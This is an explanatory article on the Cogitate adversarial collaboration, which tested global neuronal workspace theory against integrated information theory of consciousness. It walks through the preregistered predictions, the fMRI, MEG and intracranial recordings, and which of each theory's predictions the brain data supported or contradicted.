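# The Cogitate adversarial collaboration: testing global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory

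## The two theories, the agreement and the experiment

Cogitate is a research consortium that tested two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) and integrated information theory (IIT), against each other in one experiment. The theories' own proponents had agreed to the predictions beforehand. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) that brain activity matched some predictions of each theory and contradicted others. The most serious failures were IIT's prediction of lasting synchrony between visual areas at the back of the brain and GNWT's prediction of a prefrontal response when an image disappears.

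Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to see a face or feel pain. There are several theories of how the brain produces it, and for a long time each camp mostly tested its own. Rony Hirschhorn, a co-first author on the 2025 paper, said in *Oscar Ferrante, Rony Hirschhorn and Alex Lepauvre discuss putting integrated information … to the test* (Middlebrooks, 2025) that most experiments in the field start without clear predictions. Researchers interpret the results as support for one theory or another only after they have them. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design a study together and agree, before anyone has data, which results would count against each theory. This makes it harder to fit an interpretation to the results afterwards. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea in the early 2000s.

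### Two accounts of consciousness

GNWT originated in the work of Bernard Baars, and its best-known proponent is now the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. The study protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace …* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), gives the fullest outline of both theories for the purposes of the test.

According to GNWT, many local circuits in the brain work in parallel, including the visual areas that identify objects, and what they compute stays unconscious as long as it stays local. If the activity in such a circuit crosses a threshold, it activates a much wider network about 250 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Proponents call this sudden rise in activity "ignition". The network amplifies the information and broadcasts it to other systems in the brain, and a person experiences this broadcast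 as a conscious state. The broadcasting neurons have long-range connections and sit in the prefrontal cortex (PFC), at the front of the frontal lobes, and in parietal, temporal and cingulate areas. Ignition marks an update, so if a picture stays on the screen unchanged, the network does not have to keep firing, and the brain can hold the information in a silent form until something new happens.

IIT, which Giulio Tononi proposed, starts from experience. Its proponents list five properties that they take every experience to have: it exists for the subject who has it, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified, and it has definite borders. They then work out what causal properties a physical system would need to match these. Neurons in a network affect one another singly and in groups, and the full pattern of these influences is the network's cause-effect structure. Phi measures how much,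 if at all, the structure of the whole exceeds the structures of its separate parts. According to IIT, consciousness is the cause-effect structure of the set of neurons with the highest phi, and each feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of that structure.

Under the theory, the experience is identical to the structure, so the neurons that specify the structure must keep doing so for as long as the experience lasts. Proponents expect to find these neurons mainly in a "hot zone" in the posterior cortex (the occipital, temporal and parietal regions), where dense, grid-like local wiring should favour a high phi. They allow for some contribution from other regions.

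### Why the study tested places and not mathematics

Ferrante and colleagues tested what each theory proposes about the brain, because those proposals are within reach of current recording methods. They did not test the workspace as a computational design, or measure phi, which would require knowing how a system would respond to every possible disturbance of its state. Even 20 neurons, each either firing or silent, have more than a million possible states. The test focused on the areas where the proposals differ most, the PFC for GNWT and the posterior cortex for IIT. GNWT also counts parietal and higher sensory areas as part of its workspace, so conscious content at the back of the brain is consistent with it.

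A proponent whose prediction about location fails can give up the proposed location and keep the mathematics. Other theories also place consciousness in the same areas, so a successful prediction may support several theories. In his reply in the supplement to *Adversarial testing*, Dehaene objected that the experiment had left IIT's "massive mathematical backbone" untouched. That is correct, but the experiment didn't test the computational core of his own theory either.

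### How the rivals came to an agreement

In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought a small group of researchers together at the Allen Institute in Seattle to look for predictions on which theories of consciousness disagree. Proponents of more than two theories took part at first. Hirschhorn told Middlebrooks that those who did not think the proposed experiments could test their theory dropped out, and those who stayed had to agree in writing that the experiments could.

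The same foundation, the Templeton World Charity Foundation, then paid for the work. Its grant page describes a project led by Lucia Melloni that would run two studies and produce "decisive, field-transformative evidence" for one theory and against the other. The University of Birmingham's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*, which records the university's part in the project from January 2020 to August 2024, names the same funder. (The John Templeton Foundation is a separate charity.) In the protocol, Melloni and colleagues were more cautious and acknowledged that the studies might not produce an unambiguous answer.

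Melloni, of the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt, led the project with Liad Mudrik of Tel Aviv University and Michael Pitts of Reed College. Dehaene represented GNWT. Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT. The proponents helped develop the predictions and refine the design, and laboratories committed to neither theory were then to collect and analyse the data.

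The separation of proponents from data acquisition and analysis was a little looser in practice than Ferrante and colleagues state. ARC-COGITATE, the consortium's website, lists Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as the head of the Wisconsin site, which recorded from patients with electrodes in their brains. Others collected the Wisconsin data and supervised the analysis of the electrode recordings, so the overlap is probably harmless.

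The group recorded its plans in a preregistration, a dated document that makes it hard to change a hypothesis once the results are known. It amended the preregistration after pilot studies in 2019 and again after trial runs in the laboratories, then froze it before data collection began. This version fixed the design, the predictions and the expected outcomes, but left the details of the analysis open because the group wanted to develop its methods on part of the data first. A fourth version, from December 2022, added those details, and *PLOS ONE* published the protocol on 10 February 2023.

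The broad ideas were easier to agree on than the details. Alex Lepauvre, another of the first authors, told Middlebrooks that the team kept finding points that nobody had specified precisely enough to analyse, and had to go back to the theorists each time. His colleague Oscar Ferrante added that some predictions were not mutually exclusive. Both theories could be right about the same question, or a result could be relevant to one and irrelevant to the other.

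The borders of the brain regions are a good example. In 2018 the literature offered only loose terms such as "fronto-parietal network" and "posterior hot zone", which, the consortium admits in the supplement, left room for flexible and often biased readings. In 2021 the consortium compiled a list of regions from past studies but found it too coarse. The proponents supplied finer lists that December, and everyone approved the final version in June 2022, with 15 regions for the posterior cortex and 13 for the PFC. By then initial results from the first part of the data were circulating inside the consortium. The consortium answers that the final regions matched its original list and that it ran the main tests on data nobody had yet analysed. This is a good answer for two of the three recording methods, but the third, as explained below, had no data in reserve.

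### What each theory predicted

The protocol lists five points of disagreement and spreads them over two experiments. The 2025 paper covers Experiment 1 and tests three predictions. In the table, V1 and V2 are the first cortical areas to process input from the eyes, and "category areas" are later visual areas that respond most to one kind of thing, such as faces.

| Prediction | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
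| Where the brain holds conscious content | Activity in the PFC carries information about what a person sees, whatever the task. | The posterior cortex carries the most information about what a person sees, and the PFC adds nothing to it. |
| How a percept lasts | The PFC ignites briefly when a stimulus appears and again when it disappears, with silent storage in between. | Activity in the posterior cortex carries the content for as long as the experience lasts. |
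| Which areas connect | The PFC synchronises briefly with the category areas, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the stimulus appears. | The category areas synchronise with V1 and V2 for as long as the experience lasts. |

### One block of the experiment

Experiment 1 varied four aspects of visual experience: the category, identity, orientation and duration of an image. The images were faces, objects, letters and "false fonts", which are letter-like shapes that belong to no alphabet. Each category had 20 identities. Half of the images showed their subject from the front, a quarter turned to the left and a quarter to the right. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds.

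At the start of a block, the participant sees two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and is told to press a button whenever either appears, at any angle. Then 34 to 38 high-contrast grey images appear one by one at the centre of the screen. Each is followed by a blank screen for the rest of a two-second trial, and then by a short pause of random length. Two to six of the images are targets, and the other 32 include eight from each category. This is the version used for magnetic and electrode recordings. Blocks in the brain scanner were half as long.

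A non-target face in this block is relevant to the task because the participant has to look at it closely enough to reject it. A letter in the same block can be dismissed at once. In another block, where the targets are a letter and a false font, the same face is irrelevant. Participants did ten runs of four blocks in the magnetic recordings (1,440 trials), five runs with electrodes (720 trials) and eight in the scanner (576 trials). No target came back in a later block.

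Older experiments on consciousness mostly compared stimuli that people reported seeing with stimuli that they reported missing. But someone who sees a stimulus also tends to make a decision about it, remember it and report it, all of which also produces brain activity. In Experiment 1, participants reported nothing about the non-targets. If the brain's response to faces looks the same whether or not the participant is searching for a face, the search cannot explain it. Orientation and duration were irrelevant to the task in every block, so they provide an even cleaner test. For category, Ferrante and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out some remaining influence of the task.

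The participants' behaviour fits the intended division. Across all three methods, they detected 96.8% of the targets, according to the supplement. They mistakenly pressed the button for 1.73% of relevant non-targets and 0.73% of irrelevant images.

People might stop noticing irrelevant images, so the consortium gave 39 other volunteers in Frankfurt a surprise memory test after two blocks of the task. The volunteers saw 40 images from the task mixed with 20 new ones, judged whether each was old or new, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They recognized objects and letters equally well whether or not the images had been relevant to the task. They recognized faces and false fonts less well when these had been irrelevant, by 0.35 and 0.33 respectively on d′, a standard measure of how well people tell old from new. Confidence ratings showed no effect of task relevance.

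The authors conclude that it is highly unlikely that people failed to see the irrelevant images. This seems reasonable, since a weaker memory can come from a more casual look, but the conclusion relies on results for objects and letters, whereas faces play a large part in the main results. The test also does not show how long each image stayed in a person's awareness. The protocol assumes that people experience an image for as long as it is on the screen, and eye tracking confirmed that they kept looking at the right spot. Dehaene later disputed whether their minds stayed there too.

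Every image was meant to be visible, so the experiment also cannot separate conscious from unconscious processing by comparing seen and unseen presentations of the same picture. It is better suited to detecting failed predictions. If a process is necessary for consciousness, as a theory proposes, it should appear when a person looks straight at a large, clear image, and a weak signal would not easily explain its absence.

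### The participants and the recordings

The consortium recruited 256 people and used three recording methods, each at two or more sites.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It covers the whole brain in cubes two millimetres wide, which makes it the best of the three methods for locating activity. But blood flow responds slowly and the scanner took one full image every 1.5 seconds, so fMRI could not test the predictions about timing. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, in this study with 306 sensors that took a reading every millisecond. Researchers have to calculate where in the brain the signals came from, and the estimate can be wrong. Strong activity at the back of the head may leak into the estimate for the front, which is a problem because the study compares the two regions.

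Intracranial electroencephalography (iEEG) avoids both problems because its electrodes are precise in space and time. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their skulls to locate the source of their seizures. Most of the iEEG analyses used "high gamma", signal power between 70 and 150 Hz, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons. Coverage is limited because doctors choose the sites for medical reasons. The analysis of conscious content had 583 electrodes in the posterior regions and 576 in the PFC, pooled across patients as if they came from one brain. V1 and V2 together had only 12, which seriously limited the test of IIT's prediction about synchrony.

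None of the three methods recorded single neurons. All three are also correlational, as Dehaene points out in the supplement, so they cannot show that an area is necessary for an experience.

| Method | Recruited | Passed quality checks | Used to tune the analysis | Used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | 120 | 108 | 35 | 73 |
| MEG | 102 | 97 | 32 | 65 |
| iEEG | 34 | 32 | none | 28 to 31 for content and duration |

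Most of the fMRI exclusions were for head movement. The iEEG group fell well short of the 50 patients planned in the protocol, mainly because of the pandemic. The consortium kept three patients who had missed its threshold for task performance, including one who had held the response button down for most of the session.

The last two columns reflect a safeguard against chance findings, which a team will eventually get if it tries enough analyses on one set of data. For fMRI and MEG, the consortium developed its methods on a third of the participants, added the finished plan to the preregistration, and ran it on the remaining two thirds. Melloni and colleagues had planned to split the data in half. The change left more people for the test. The two sets gave largely compatible results.

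The iEEG data were not split this way. Ferrante and colleagues explain that there were too few patients and that electrode placement depended too much on chance. This is understandable, but it leaves the study's most precise recordings, which provide much of its evidence on timing, without a fresh sample to confirm them.

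## Where conscious content was found and which areas synchronised

Two of the three predictions in the 2025 paper are about place: where the brain holds conscious content, and which areas synchronise.

### Decoding across tasks

The consortium tested whether a region carries information about an image by trying to decode the image from the region's activity. Decoding means training a classifier, a program that sorts patterns into classes, on some trials and measuring its accuracy on others.

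For the intracranial recordings, Ferrante and colleagues pooled the prefrontal electrodes of 29 patients, which gave 576 readings of high-gamma power for every 0.02 seconds of a trial. They kept the 200 electrodes that best separated faces from objects. They trained the classifier to tell the two apart using only blocks in which the targets were a letter and a false font, so nobody was looking for a face or an object. They tested it on blocks in which the targets were a face and an object, then repeated the procedure with the training and test blocks swapped. Accuracy above the 50% expected by chance means that the activity that distinguishes a face from an object is at least partly the same whether or not the person is searching for either. To see how high the accuracy could get by luck, the team shuffled the labels and repeated the analysis 1,000 times.

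The consortium never compared faces with letters. Only one of the two was relevant to the task in any block, so a classifier could have told them apart just by detecting the participants' search for targets. Orientation was never relevant, so the consortium combined the trials from both tasks and trained the classifier to separate front, left and right views, with a chance level of 33%.

### The rule for passing

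The test was critical for GNWT because the PFC can only broadcast information it carries. In the protocol by Melloni and colleagues, the theory predicted that the PFC would carry information about both the category and the orientation of an image between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after it appeared.

A failure would have mattered less to IIT's proponents. In IIT, experience depends on the effects neurons have on one another, so an outside observer may be able to extract information from a region that contributes nothing to the experience.

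Ferrante and colleagues give two inconsistent criteria for a theory to pass. In their results, a theory passes only if its regions allow decoding of both category (for at least one pair, such as faces and objects) and orientation (for at least one category). In their discussion, evidence for any one feature (for example, "decoding of category or orientation") is enough to rule out failure. The difference matters for GNWT, which did well on category but badly on orientation.

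The strict rule is better suited to this prediction because the consortium presents it as the preregistered rule and states it specifically for decoding. The lenient rule, which required the expected pattern in only one of category, identity or orientation, fits the prediction about how a percept lasts. IIT's prediction also required that adding the PFC to the posterior cortex not improve decoding.

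### Category in both regions, orientation mostly in one

| What the classifier had to separate | Method | Posterior cortex | PFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces and objects (chance 50%) | iEEG | above 95% | about 70% |
| Faces and objects (chance 50%) | fMRI | about 75% | about 60% |
| Three views of a face (chance 33%) | iEEG | about 95% | not above chance |
| Three views of a face (chance 33%) | MEG | about 75% | 35% |
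| Three views of a face (chance 33%) | fMRI | about 45% | not above chance |

The results for category matched both theories' predictions. Classifiers could distinguish faces from objects using either electrode or MEG recordings, in both the posterior cortex and the PFC. In the PFC, the electrode recordings allowed this only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the image appeared, and fMRI located the category information in parts of the middle and inferior frontal cortex. The PFC result is a real success for GNWT because the classifier had to work across tasks.

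The evidence for letters and false fonts is weaker. According to the supplement by Ferrante and colleagues, fMRI showed no prefrontal difference between them that carried over from one task to the other. About 140 prefrontal voxels (the scanner's two-millimetre cubes) distinguished the two when participants were searching for a letter and a false font. MEG separated them in the PFC only when the team combined images of all durations. The rule required only one pair of categories, so GNWT still passes this half of the test, but some of the category information in the PFC may depend on the task.

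For orientation, the consortium also calculated the Bayes factor BF01, which measures how many times better the data fit "no effect" than "an effect". It took values above 3 as real support for no effect. In the prefrontal electrodes, BF01 for face orientation ranged from 5.11 to 8.65. In fMRI, between 34% and 55% of prefrontal voxels supported the absence of orientation information, with BF01 values from 3 to 71.5. Between 1% and 9% supported its presence, and the rest were inconclusive.

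MEG was the exception for one category, where it decoded orientation from the PFC with 35% accuracy. This is barely above chance, but the data were nearly 12,000 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. The signal may still have come from elsewhere, because the posterior cortex carried a strong orientation signal and the consortium could not rule out that some of it had leaked into the PFC estimate. For the other three categories, MEG found no orientation information in the PFC, although the Bayes factors (1.98 to 2.75) were too low to confirm that there was none.

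A failure to decode information from a brain area does not prove that the information is missing there. The orientation of objects was as visible on the screen as that of faces, yet it could not be decoded from the electrode or fMRI recordings, even in posterior cortex. The case against the PFC therefore depends on faces, letters and false fonts, whose orientation could be decoded from posterior cortex in the same recordings.

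The results for identity were similar. The consortium used representational similarity analysis, which tests whether activity is more alike across showings of the same item than across showings of different items. It found no identity information in the prefrontal electrodes for any category. In the posterior electrodes, it found identity information for objects, letters and false fonts, but not for faces. Each calculation used only three showings of an item per patient, so the analysis could easily have missed a weak signal.

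### Adding the prefrontal cortex

The consortium then compared classifiers that used only posterior signals with classifiers that also used prefrontal signals. An improvement from adding prefrontal signals would have counted against IIT, but there was none in the electrode or MEG recordings. For the electrodes, the Bayes factor in favour of no improvement (BF01) was 1,205 for face orientation and above 19,000 for both pairs of categories. For MEG, it was between 3.05 and 4.70, which is only just enough to count as support.

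The first version of this test left out the inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in the PFC that IIT's proponents include in an extended list of the theory's regions. The consortium reran the test with the sulcus included because critics could have blamed the result on its omission. Outside fMRI, accuracy again did not improve, and for category it fell in the electrode data, probably because the prefrontal signals added noise. In fMRI, accuracy rose by about 1% without the sulcus and 2% with it. The consortium did not count this against IIT because the original prediction excluded fMRI as too slow.

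This result does little to distinguish between the theories. Under GNWT, the PFC broadcasts information that other areas have already processed, so it need not add any of its own. The electrode result is also limited because, if the posterior electrodes alone can separate faces from objects more than 95% of the time, accuracy has little room to improve.

### Does the workspace broadcast everything a person sees?

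People who look at a face turned to the left normally see which way it is turned. If the PFC carries only the information that it is a face, something else must account for their experience of its angle. Ferrante and colleagues ask whether the PFC broadcasts all conscious content or only part of it, such as categories and abstract concepts. Proponents of GNWT could assign the details to the parietal and higher sensory parts of the workspace, but the PFC would then have a smaller role than they have given it. The same problem affects higher-order theories in which the PFC supplies the content of visual experience, but not those in which it only makes content held in posterior areas conscious.

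Dehaene answers in the supplement that the information may be present in the PFC but hard to record. In posterior regions, neurons with similar preferences sit close together, so an electrode that pools tens of thousands of them can still pick up a difference. In the PFC, he argues, neurons with different preferences are intermixed, and a conscious content corresponds to a pattern across millions of them. He therefore gives more weight to the successful decoding of faces and objects than to the failures, and cites single-neuron recordings that show more precise prefrontal codes.

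This is plausible, and the study doesn't refute it, because none of its methods recorded single neurons. But the same electrodes detected category in the PFC, so the mixing would have to hide orientation much more thoroughly than category. The theory leaders had also agreed before data collection that this combination of methods was the most conclusive available. If the methods are too coarse to find orientation in the PFC, this part of the test was never likely to count against GNWT, and GNWT's proponents could have objected when they approved the test.

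Dehaene also doubts, with some reason, that participants were ever aware of orientation. Targets counted at any angle, so participants had no reason to attend to it. In the surprise memory test they judged only whether an image was old or new, and nobody measured whether they noticed which way a face was turned. Still, Dehaene co-wrote the protocol, which describes orientation as clearly seen and predicts that it will be decodable from the PFC. His doubt would be more convincing if he had raised it there. Asking participants about orientation could settle the matter, but it would also make orientation relevant to the task.

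In *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, defenders of the theory focus on two results they count as confirmations, the decoding of content in inferior frontal cortex and the synchronisation between sensory and prefrontal areas for task-irrelevant images. They add that the theory's most central predictions concern the contrast between conscious and unconscious processing, which the experiment could not test. This limitation does not explain why the PFC carried the category of a face but so little about its angle.

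IIT's proponents can accept that some content can be decoded from frontal cortex. In their reply, Boly, Koch and Tononi allow that parts of the inferior frontal gyrus may contribute an abstract or evaluative aspect to the experience of a face. They predict that a person would still see faces if the PFC were inactive. Decoding cannot test this prediction, because it shows where information is, not whether the experience depends on it.

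### How the consortium measured synchrony

The prediction about connections between areas was critical for both theories. IIT's proponents hold that seeing a face combines a general concept, which they assign to higher visual areas, with particular contours in a particular place, which they assign to V1 and V2. If the experience binds these together, the neurons involved should affect one another, so they predicted lasting synchrony in the gamma band, the fast rhythms most closely linked to the firing of neurons. GNWT's proponents predicted brief synchrony with the PFC in the gamma band or the slower beta band.

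The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). A rhythmic signal goes through repeated cycles, and its phase is its position in the cycle, written as an angle. The relative phase of two sites is the difference between their angles. If the sites synchronise, their relative phase at a given moment should be similar from trial to trial. PPC takes every possible pair of trials, calculates the cosine of the difference between their relative phases, and averages the results:

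PPC(f, t) = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(θⱼ(f, t) − θₖ(f, t)), summed over all pairs of trials with j < k

Here N is the number of trials, and θⱼ(f, t) is the relative phase of the two sites in trial j at frequency f and time t. Suppose there are three trials with relative phases of 0°, 0° and 90°. The first two are the same, so the cosine of their difference is 1. Each differs from the third by 90°, so the other two cosines are 0. PPC is the average of the three cosines, which is 1/3. If all three relative phases were the same, PPC would be 1, and over many trials with random relative phases it would be close to 0.

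The consortium used images that were irrelevant to the task and lasted 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. It tested whether synchrony depended on content: a face-selective site had to synchronise with V1 and V2, or with the PFC, more strongly for faces than for objects. A high PPC does not prove that two areas are communicating. If an image triggers a response in both areas with a fixed delay between them, their relative phase will be consistent from trial to trial even if neither influences the other. The consortium therefore checked how much of each effect remained after removing this stimulus-evoked response.

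### Neither theory passed the preregistered test

In the electrode recordings, category-selective sites synchronised with V1 and V2 only early, for less than 0.75 seconds, and at frequencies between 2 and 25 Hz. The evoked response explained most of this effect. IIT's proponents had predicted sustained synchrony in the gamma band. The Bayes factors for its absence ranged from 1.15 to 4.9, so some comparisons were inconclusive. The category-selective sites showed no content-specific synchrony with the PFC in GNWT's time window, with Bayes factors from 2.62 to 5.32.

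In MEG, face-selective areas synchronised with both V1/V2 and the PFC, but the synchrony was again early, below 25 Hz and mostly due to the evoked response. In the gamma band, every Bayes factor was above 3 in favour of no effect. The synchrony with the PFC, but not with V1/V2, also appeared in the 32 participants whose data the consortium had used to tune its methods.

After these results, the consortium added a second measure, dynamic functional connectivity (DFC), which tests whether the strength of the signals at two sites rises and falls together. DFC ignores the signals' phases, which makes it less sensitive to noise. The team removed the evoked response before the main analysis. In the electrode recordings, both face-selective and object-selective sites now showed gamma-band connections with the PFC in the time window GNWT's proponents had predicted. Object-selective sites also connected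 with V1 and V2, but only briefly. Face-selective sites showed little sign of a connection with V1 and V2, but the evidence was inconclusive (Bayes factor 1.3).

The DFC result therefore fits GNWT better than IIT. But the consortium chose DFC only after the agreed measure had failed, and there was no fresh sample of electrode data to repeat the analysis on. MEG gives some independent support, since a brief connection between face-selective areas and the PFC appeared in both the tuning sample and the main sample. However, the MEG connection was below 25 Hz, while the electrodes showed one in the gamma band. The exploratory DFC result is the best evidence GNWT's defenders have when they cite synchronisation with the PFC as a confirmation.

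In fMRI, the consortium looked for areas whose activity was more closely linked to that of the face area when people saw faces than when they saw objects. It found V1 and V2, the inferior frontal gyrus and the intraparietal sulcus, which is consistent with both theories. However, the result was significant only when relevant and irrelevant images were combined, and the smaller tuning sample did not show the same pattern, which the consortium attributes to that sample's size. To check whether the task had produced the links, the consortium went back to the electrode data and found DFC between face-selective sites and both V2 and the inferior frontal gyrus in each task. It found nothing in the equivalent fMRI analysis for objects.

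### IIT's reply on synchrony

Boly, Koch and Tononi accept that the results do not support their prediction, but they suspect that limited recordings are the reason. They note that this analysis had 12 electrodes in V1 and V2, compared with 472 in the PFC. The comparisons of V1 and V2 with face-selective and object-selective sites each came from four patients.

The IIT proponents also object to the choice of electrodes. The preregistered plan required sites that stayed active in three time windows, the last of them 1.3 to 1.5 seconds after onset. The consortium had so few suitable electrodes that it dropped this requirement and included sites with only a brief response. The proponents say this brought in areas that were less likely to support the experience, which may partly explain why the synchrony was brief. They also object that the consortium selected MEG signals by their response across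 many frequencies instead of by gamma activity. They add that small eye movements became more frequent after half a second, so an image may have shifted to different neurons in V1 and V2.

Ferrante and colleagues answer that restricting the analysis to active electrodes gave similar results. They concede that sparse coverage may have contributed to the failure to find the predicted synchrony, but say that their study offered the best conditions so far for testing the prediction. They still regard this failure as the most direct challenge to IIT. The electrode result comes from very few participants. The MEG result is stronger evidence because it covered V1 and V2 in 65 participants, although MEG cannot locate signals as precisely.

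The IIT proponents also suggest that they may have predicted the wrong frequency band, and point to the synchrony between 2 and 25 Hz. But this synchrony faded within 0.75 seconds, while the images stayed on the screen for at least a second, and the evoked response accounted for most of it. Changing the band would therefore not give them the sustained synchrony they predicted. They hope a separate project, which repeats the experiment in monkeys with many more electrodes, will show whether sustained synchrony exists.

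## How a percept is maintained and the missing prefrontal response at offset

The remaining prediction in the 2025 paper is about what the brain does while an image stays on the screen and when the image disappears.

### Why GNWT's proponents expected a second ignition

IIT's proponents predicted that activity in the posterior cortex would carry the content of an image for as long as the experience lasted, which here meant until the image disappeared.

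GNWT's proponents expected the PFC to ignite twice because they think of ignition as an update to an internal model of the world, as Melloni and colleagues explain in the protocol. Once the model includes a face, the workspace can process other thoughts while a latent trace maintains the face, probably through brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons. Some researchers have proposed the same mechanism for working memory, because neurons sometimes stop firing while a person holds an item in mind.

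When a blank screen replaces the face, the model is out of date because it still includes a face. The mismatch produces an error signal and the model has to be updated again, so the PFC should briefly ignite a second time. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the experience can still be continuous even though the bursts are separate, because it can last from one update to the next.

IIT's prediction would pass only if posterior activity lasted as long as the image and carried information about its content. GNWT's prediction required only bursts of prefrontal activity when the image appeared and when it disappeared, because the consortium expected the content of the second burst to be hard to detect.

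### Three durations and three time windows

The consortium measured activity in three time windows, counted from when the image appeared. Each window starts 0.3 seconds after one of the three image durations ends, when GNWT's proponents expected the offset ignition. The table shows which theory's proponents expected a response in each case.

| Image duration | 0.8–1.0 s | 1.3–1.5 s | 1.8–2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
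| 0.5 s | GNWT | neither | neither |
| 1.0 s | IIT | GNWT | neither |
| 1.5 s | IIT | IIT | GNWT |

The two theories never predict a response in the same cell, so an electrode that follows one pattern cannot also follow the other.

For each electrode, the consortium took the high-gamma power in these windows on trials with task-irrelevant images and fitted several statistical models to it. In the simplest model, power was constant. In others, it depended on the image's duration, the time window or both. Two more models added the GNWT and IIT patterns from the table. Each of these also had a version in which the pattern could differ between categories, so that the analysis would not miss an electrode that responded only to faces.

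The consortium compared the models by their Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that improves with a better fit and worsens with every extra parameter. The model with the lowest score wins. The difference between two scores also gives an approximate Bayes factor:

BF01 ≈ exp[(BIC₁ − BIC₀) / 2]

BIC₁ is the score of the theory's model, and BIC₀ is the score of a model without the predicted effect. A gap of 2.2 points gives a Bayes factor of 3.

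### No offset response in the prefrontal electrodes

The analysis covered 655 prefrontal electrodes in 31 patients. When an image appeared, 99 responded regardless of category and 24 responded selectively. None showed the predicted combination of an onset and an offset response, and BF01 was above 3 for every electrode. The method can detect this combination, since it did so in 10 electrodes in visual cortex.

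Averaging over windows of 0.2 seconds could have hidden a very short burst. The consortium therefore looked between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds after onset and offset for any stretch of at least 0.02 seconds in which activity rose above baseline. Nine prefrontal electrodes showed such a rise after onset, and none did after offset.

There were nine electrodes rather than 123 partly because each had to respond in both tasks. Many of the onset responses may also have come too early for the later window, since the original search for responsive electrodes covered 0.05 to 0.35 seconds. Dehaene now puts the start of ignition at about 0.2 seconds. If ignition can come early at onset, it might also come early at offset.

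The consortium checked for this by training a classifier to identify how long the image had lasted from each electrode's activity, without specifying when a response should occur. The classifier succeeded for 47 posterior electrodes but only four prefrontal ones, and the consortium did not correct for the number of tests. With 655 electrodes and four categories, about six could pass by chance. One of the four, in the inferior frontal sulcus, responded at both onset and offset, but after only 0.15 seconds. This single electrode is very little support for the theory, in which the whole workspace takes part in an update.

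### Did the content come back?

The consortium also used representational similarity analysis to track what the activity represented over time. It compared the pattern across a region's electrodes at one moment with the pattern at another. If the response to a face at 0.4 seconds resembles the response to another face at 1.4 seconds more than the response to an object, the region carried some of the same category information at both moments. Repeating this for every pair of moments in the 1.5-second trials gives a square map. IIT's proponents expected similarity for as long as the image was on the screen, while GNWT's proponents expected it only within and between the bursts after onset and offset.

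The consortium measured the match between the real and predicted maps with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. For task-irrelevant faces and objects, the posterior map matched the IIT pattern well (0.62) but did not match the GNWT pattern (−0.01). IIT's pattern also fitted significantly better than GNWT's for the identity of objects. For most other comparisons of category and identity, IIT's pattern matched the data, but not significantly better than GNWT's.

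In the prefrontal cortex, the match with the GNWT pattern for irrelevant faces and objects was 0.17 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The map showed category information after the image appeared but not after it disappeared. When participants were looking for a face and an object, the prefrontal information was stronger and lasted longer, but it did not return when the image disappeared.

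Three further checks also showed no prefrontal response at offset. The first kept only the 200 most informative electrodes, which made the prefrontal signal at onset clearer. The second moved the time windows to allow for an earlier ignition, and the third was a decoding analysis that aligned trials to the moment the image disappeared. Ferrante and colleagues add that their results agree with two independent studies that used comparable methods, by Vishne and colleagues (2023) and Broday-Dvir and colleagues (2023).

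### A possible offset response in MEG

The best sign of an offset response came from MEG. Alpha power, the strength of the brain's 8–13 Hz rhythm, tends to fall when neurons become more active, so an ignition should appear as a dip. The consortium found the predicted dip in two of the 11 prefrontal areas it tested, both in the anterior part of the cingulate cortex.

This evidence is fragile. In the scores Ferrante and colleagues list in the supplement, the GNWT model beat a simpler model based only on image duration by 3.4 points in one area and 1.5 in the other, which correspond to Bayes factors of only about 5 and 2. Because alpha is slow, the consortium repeated the analysis with the windows shifted 0.2 seconds later, and the GNWT pattern disappeared from the PFC.

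When the consortium compared activity directly with its level just before offset, it found a dip in eight of the 11 areas after 0.4 seconds, but in none after 0.6 seconds and in none when the images were relevant to the task. After it removed gradual changes that had built up while the image was on the screen, the only remaining offset response came within 0.25 seconds. The posterior cortex also showed this response, and its offset response was generally larger, so the prefrontal signal may have leaked from there.

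The alpha results are too weak to count as a success for GNWT, but they leave open the possibility of an offset response in parts of the PFC that the electrodes covered poorly, especially deep areas near the midline.

### How much of the posterior cortex kept going?

IIT passed this test, but only a small part of the posterior cortex behaved as predicted. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 194 responded to the images and 25 tracked their duration. Twelve of those 25 did so for every image category and were mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 were selective, mainly for faces, and were in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

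Only eight of the 53 face-selective electrodes (15%) stayed active for as long as the face was visible. Most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared. The models covered only particular time windows, so the consortium also tested whether activity continued throughout. For each trial, it used the time when activity dropped to estimate how long the image had been shown, and counted the estimate as correct if it was within 0.15 seconds of the true duration. This test confirmed continuous activity in 15 of the 25 electrodes.

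Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the neural basis of a lasting percept may be sparse. IIT does not require every face-selective site to be part of that basis, but its proponents would have to explain why most of these sites, in the region where they expect consciousness to arise, stopped responding while the face was still visible.

Orientation is a bigger problem for IIT. The similarity analysis showed weak information about the orientation of faces in the posterior cortex after onset, but it had faded by 0.5 seconds. No category showed lasting orientation information in this analysis, although classifiers could decode orientation from the posterior cortex with all three recording methods. IIT passed because the rule required lasting information about only one feature. If a person continues to see which way a face is turned, IIT's proponents need to explain what maintains that part of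 the experience. If Dehaene is right to doubt that participants noticed orientation, that would help IIT here too.

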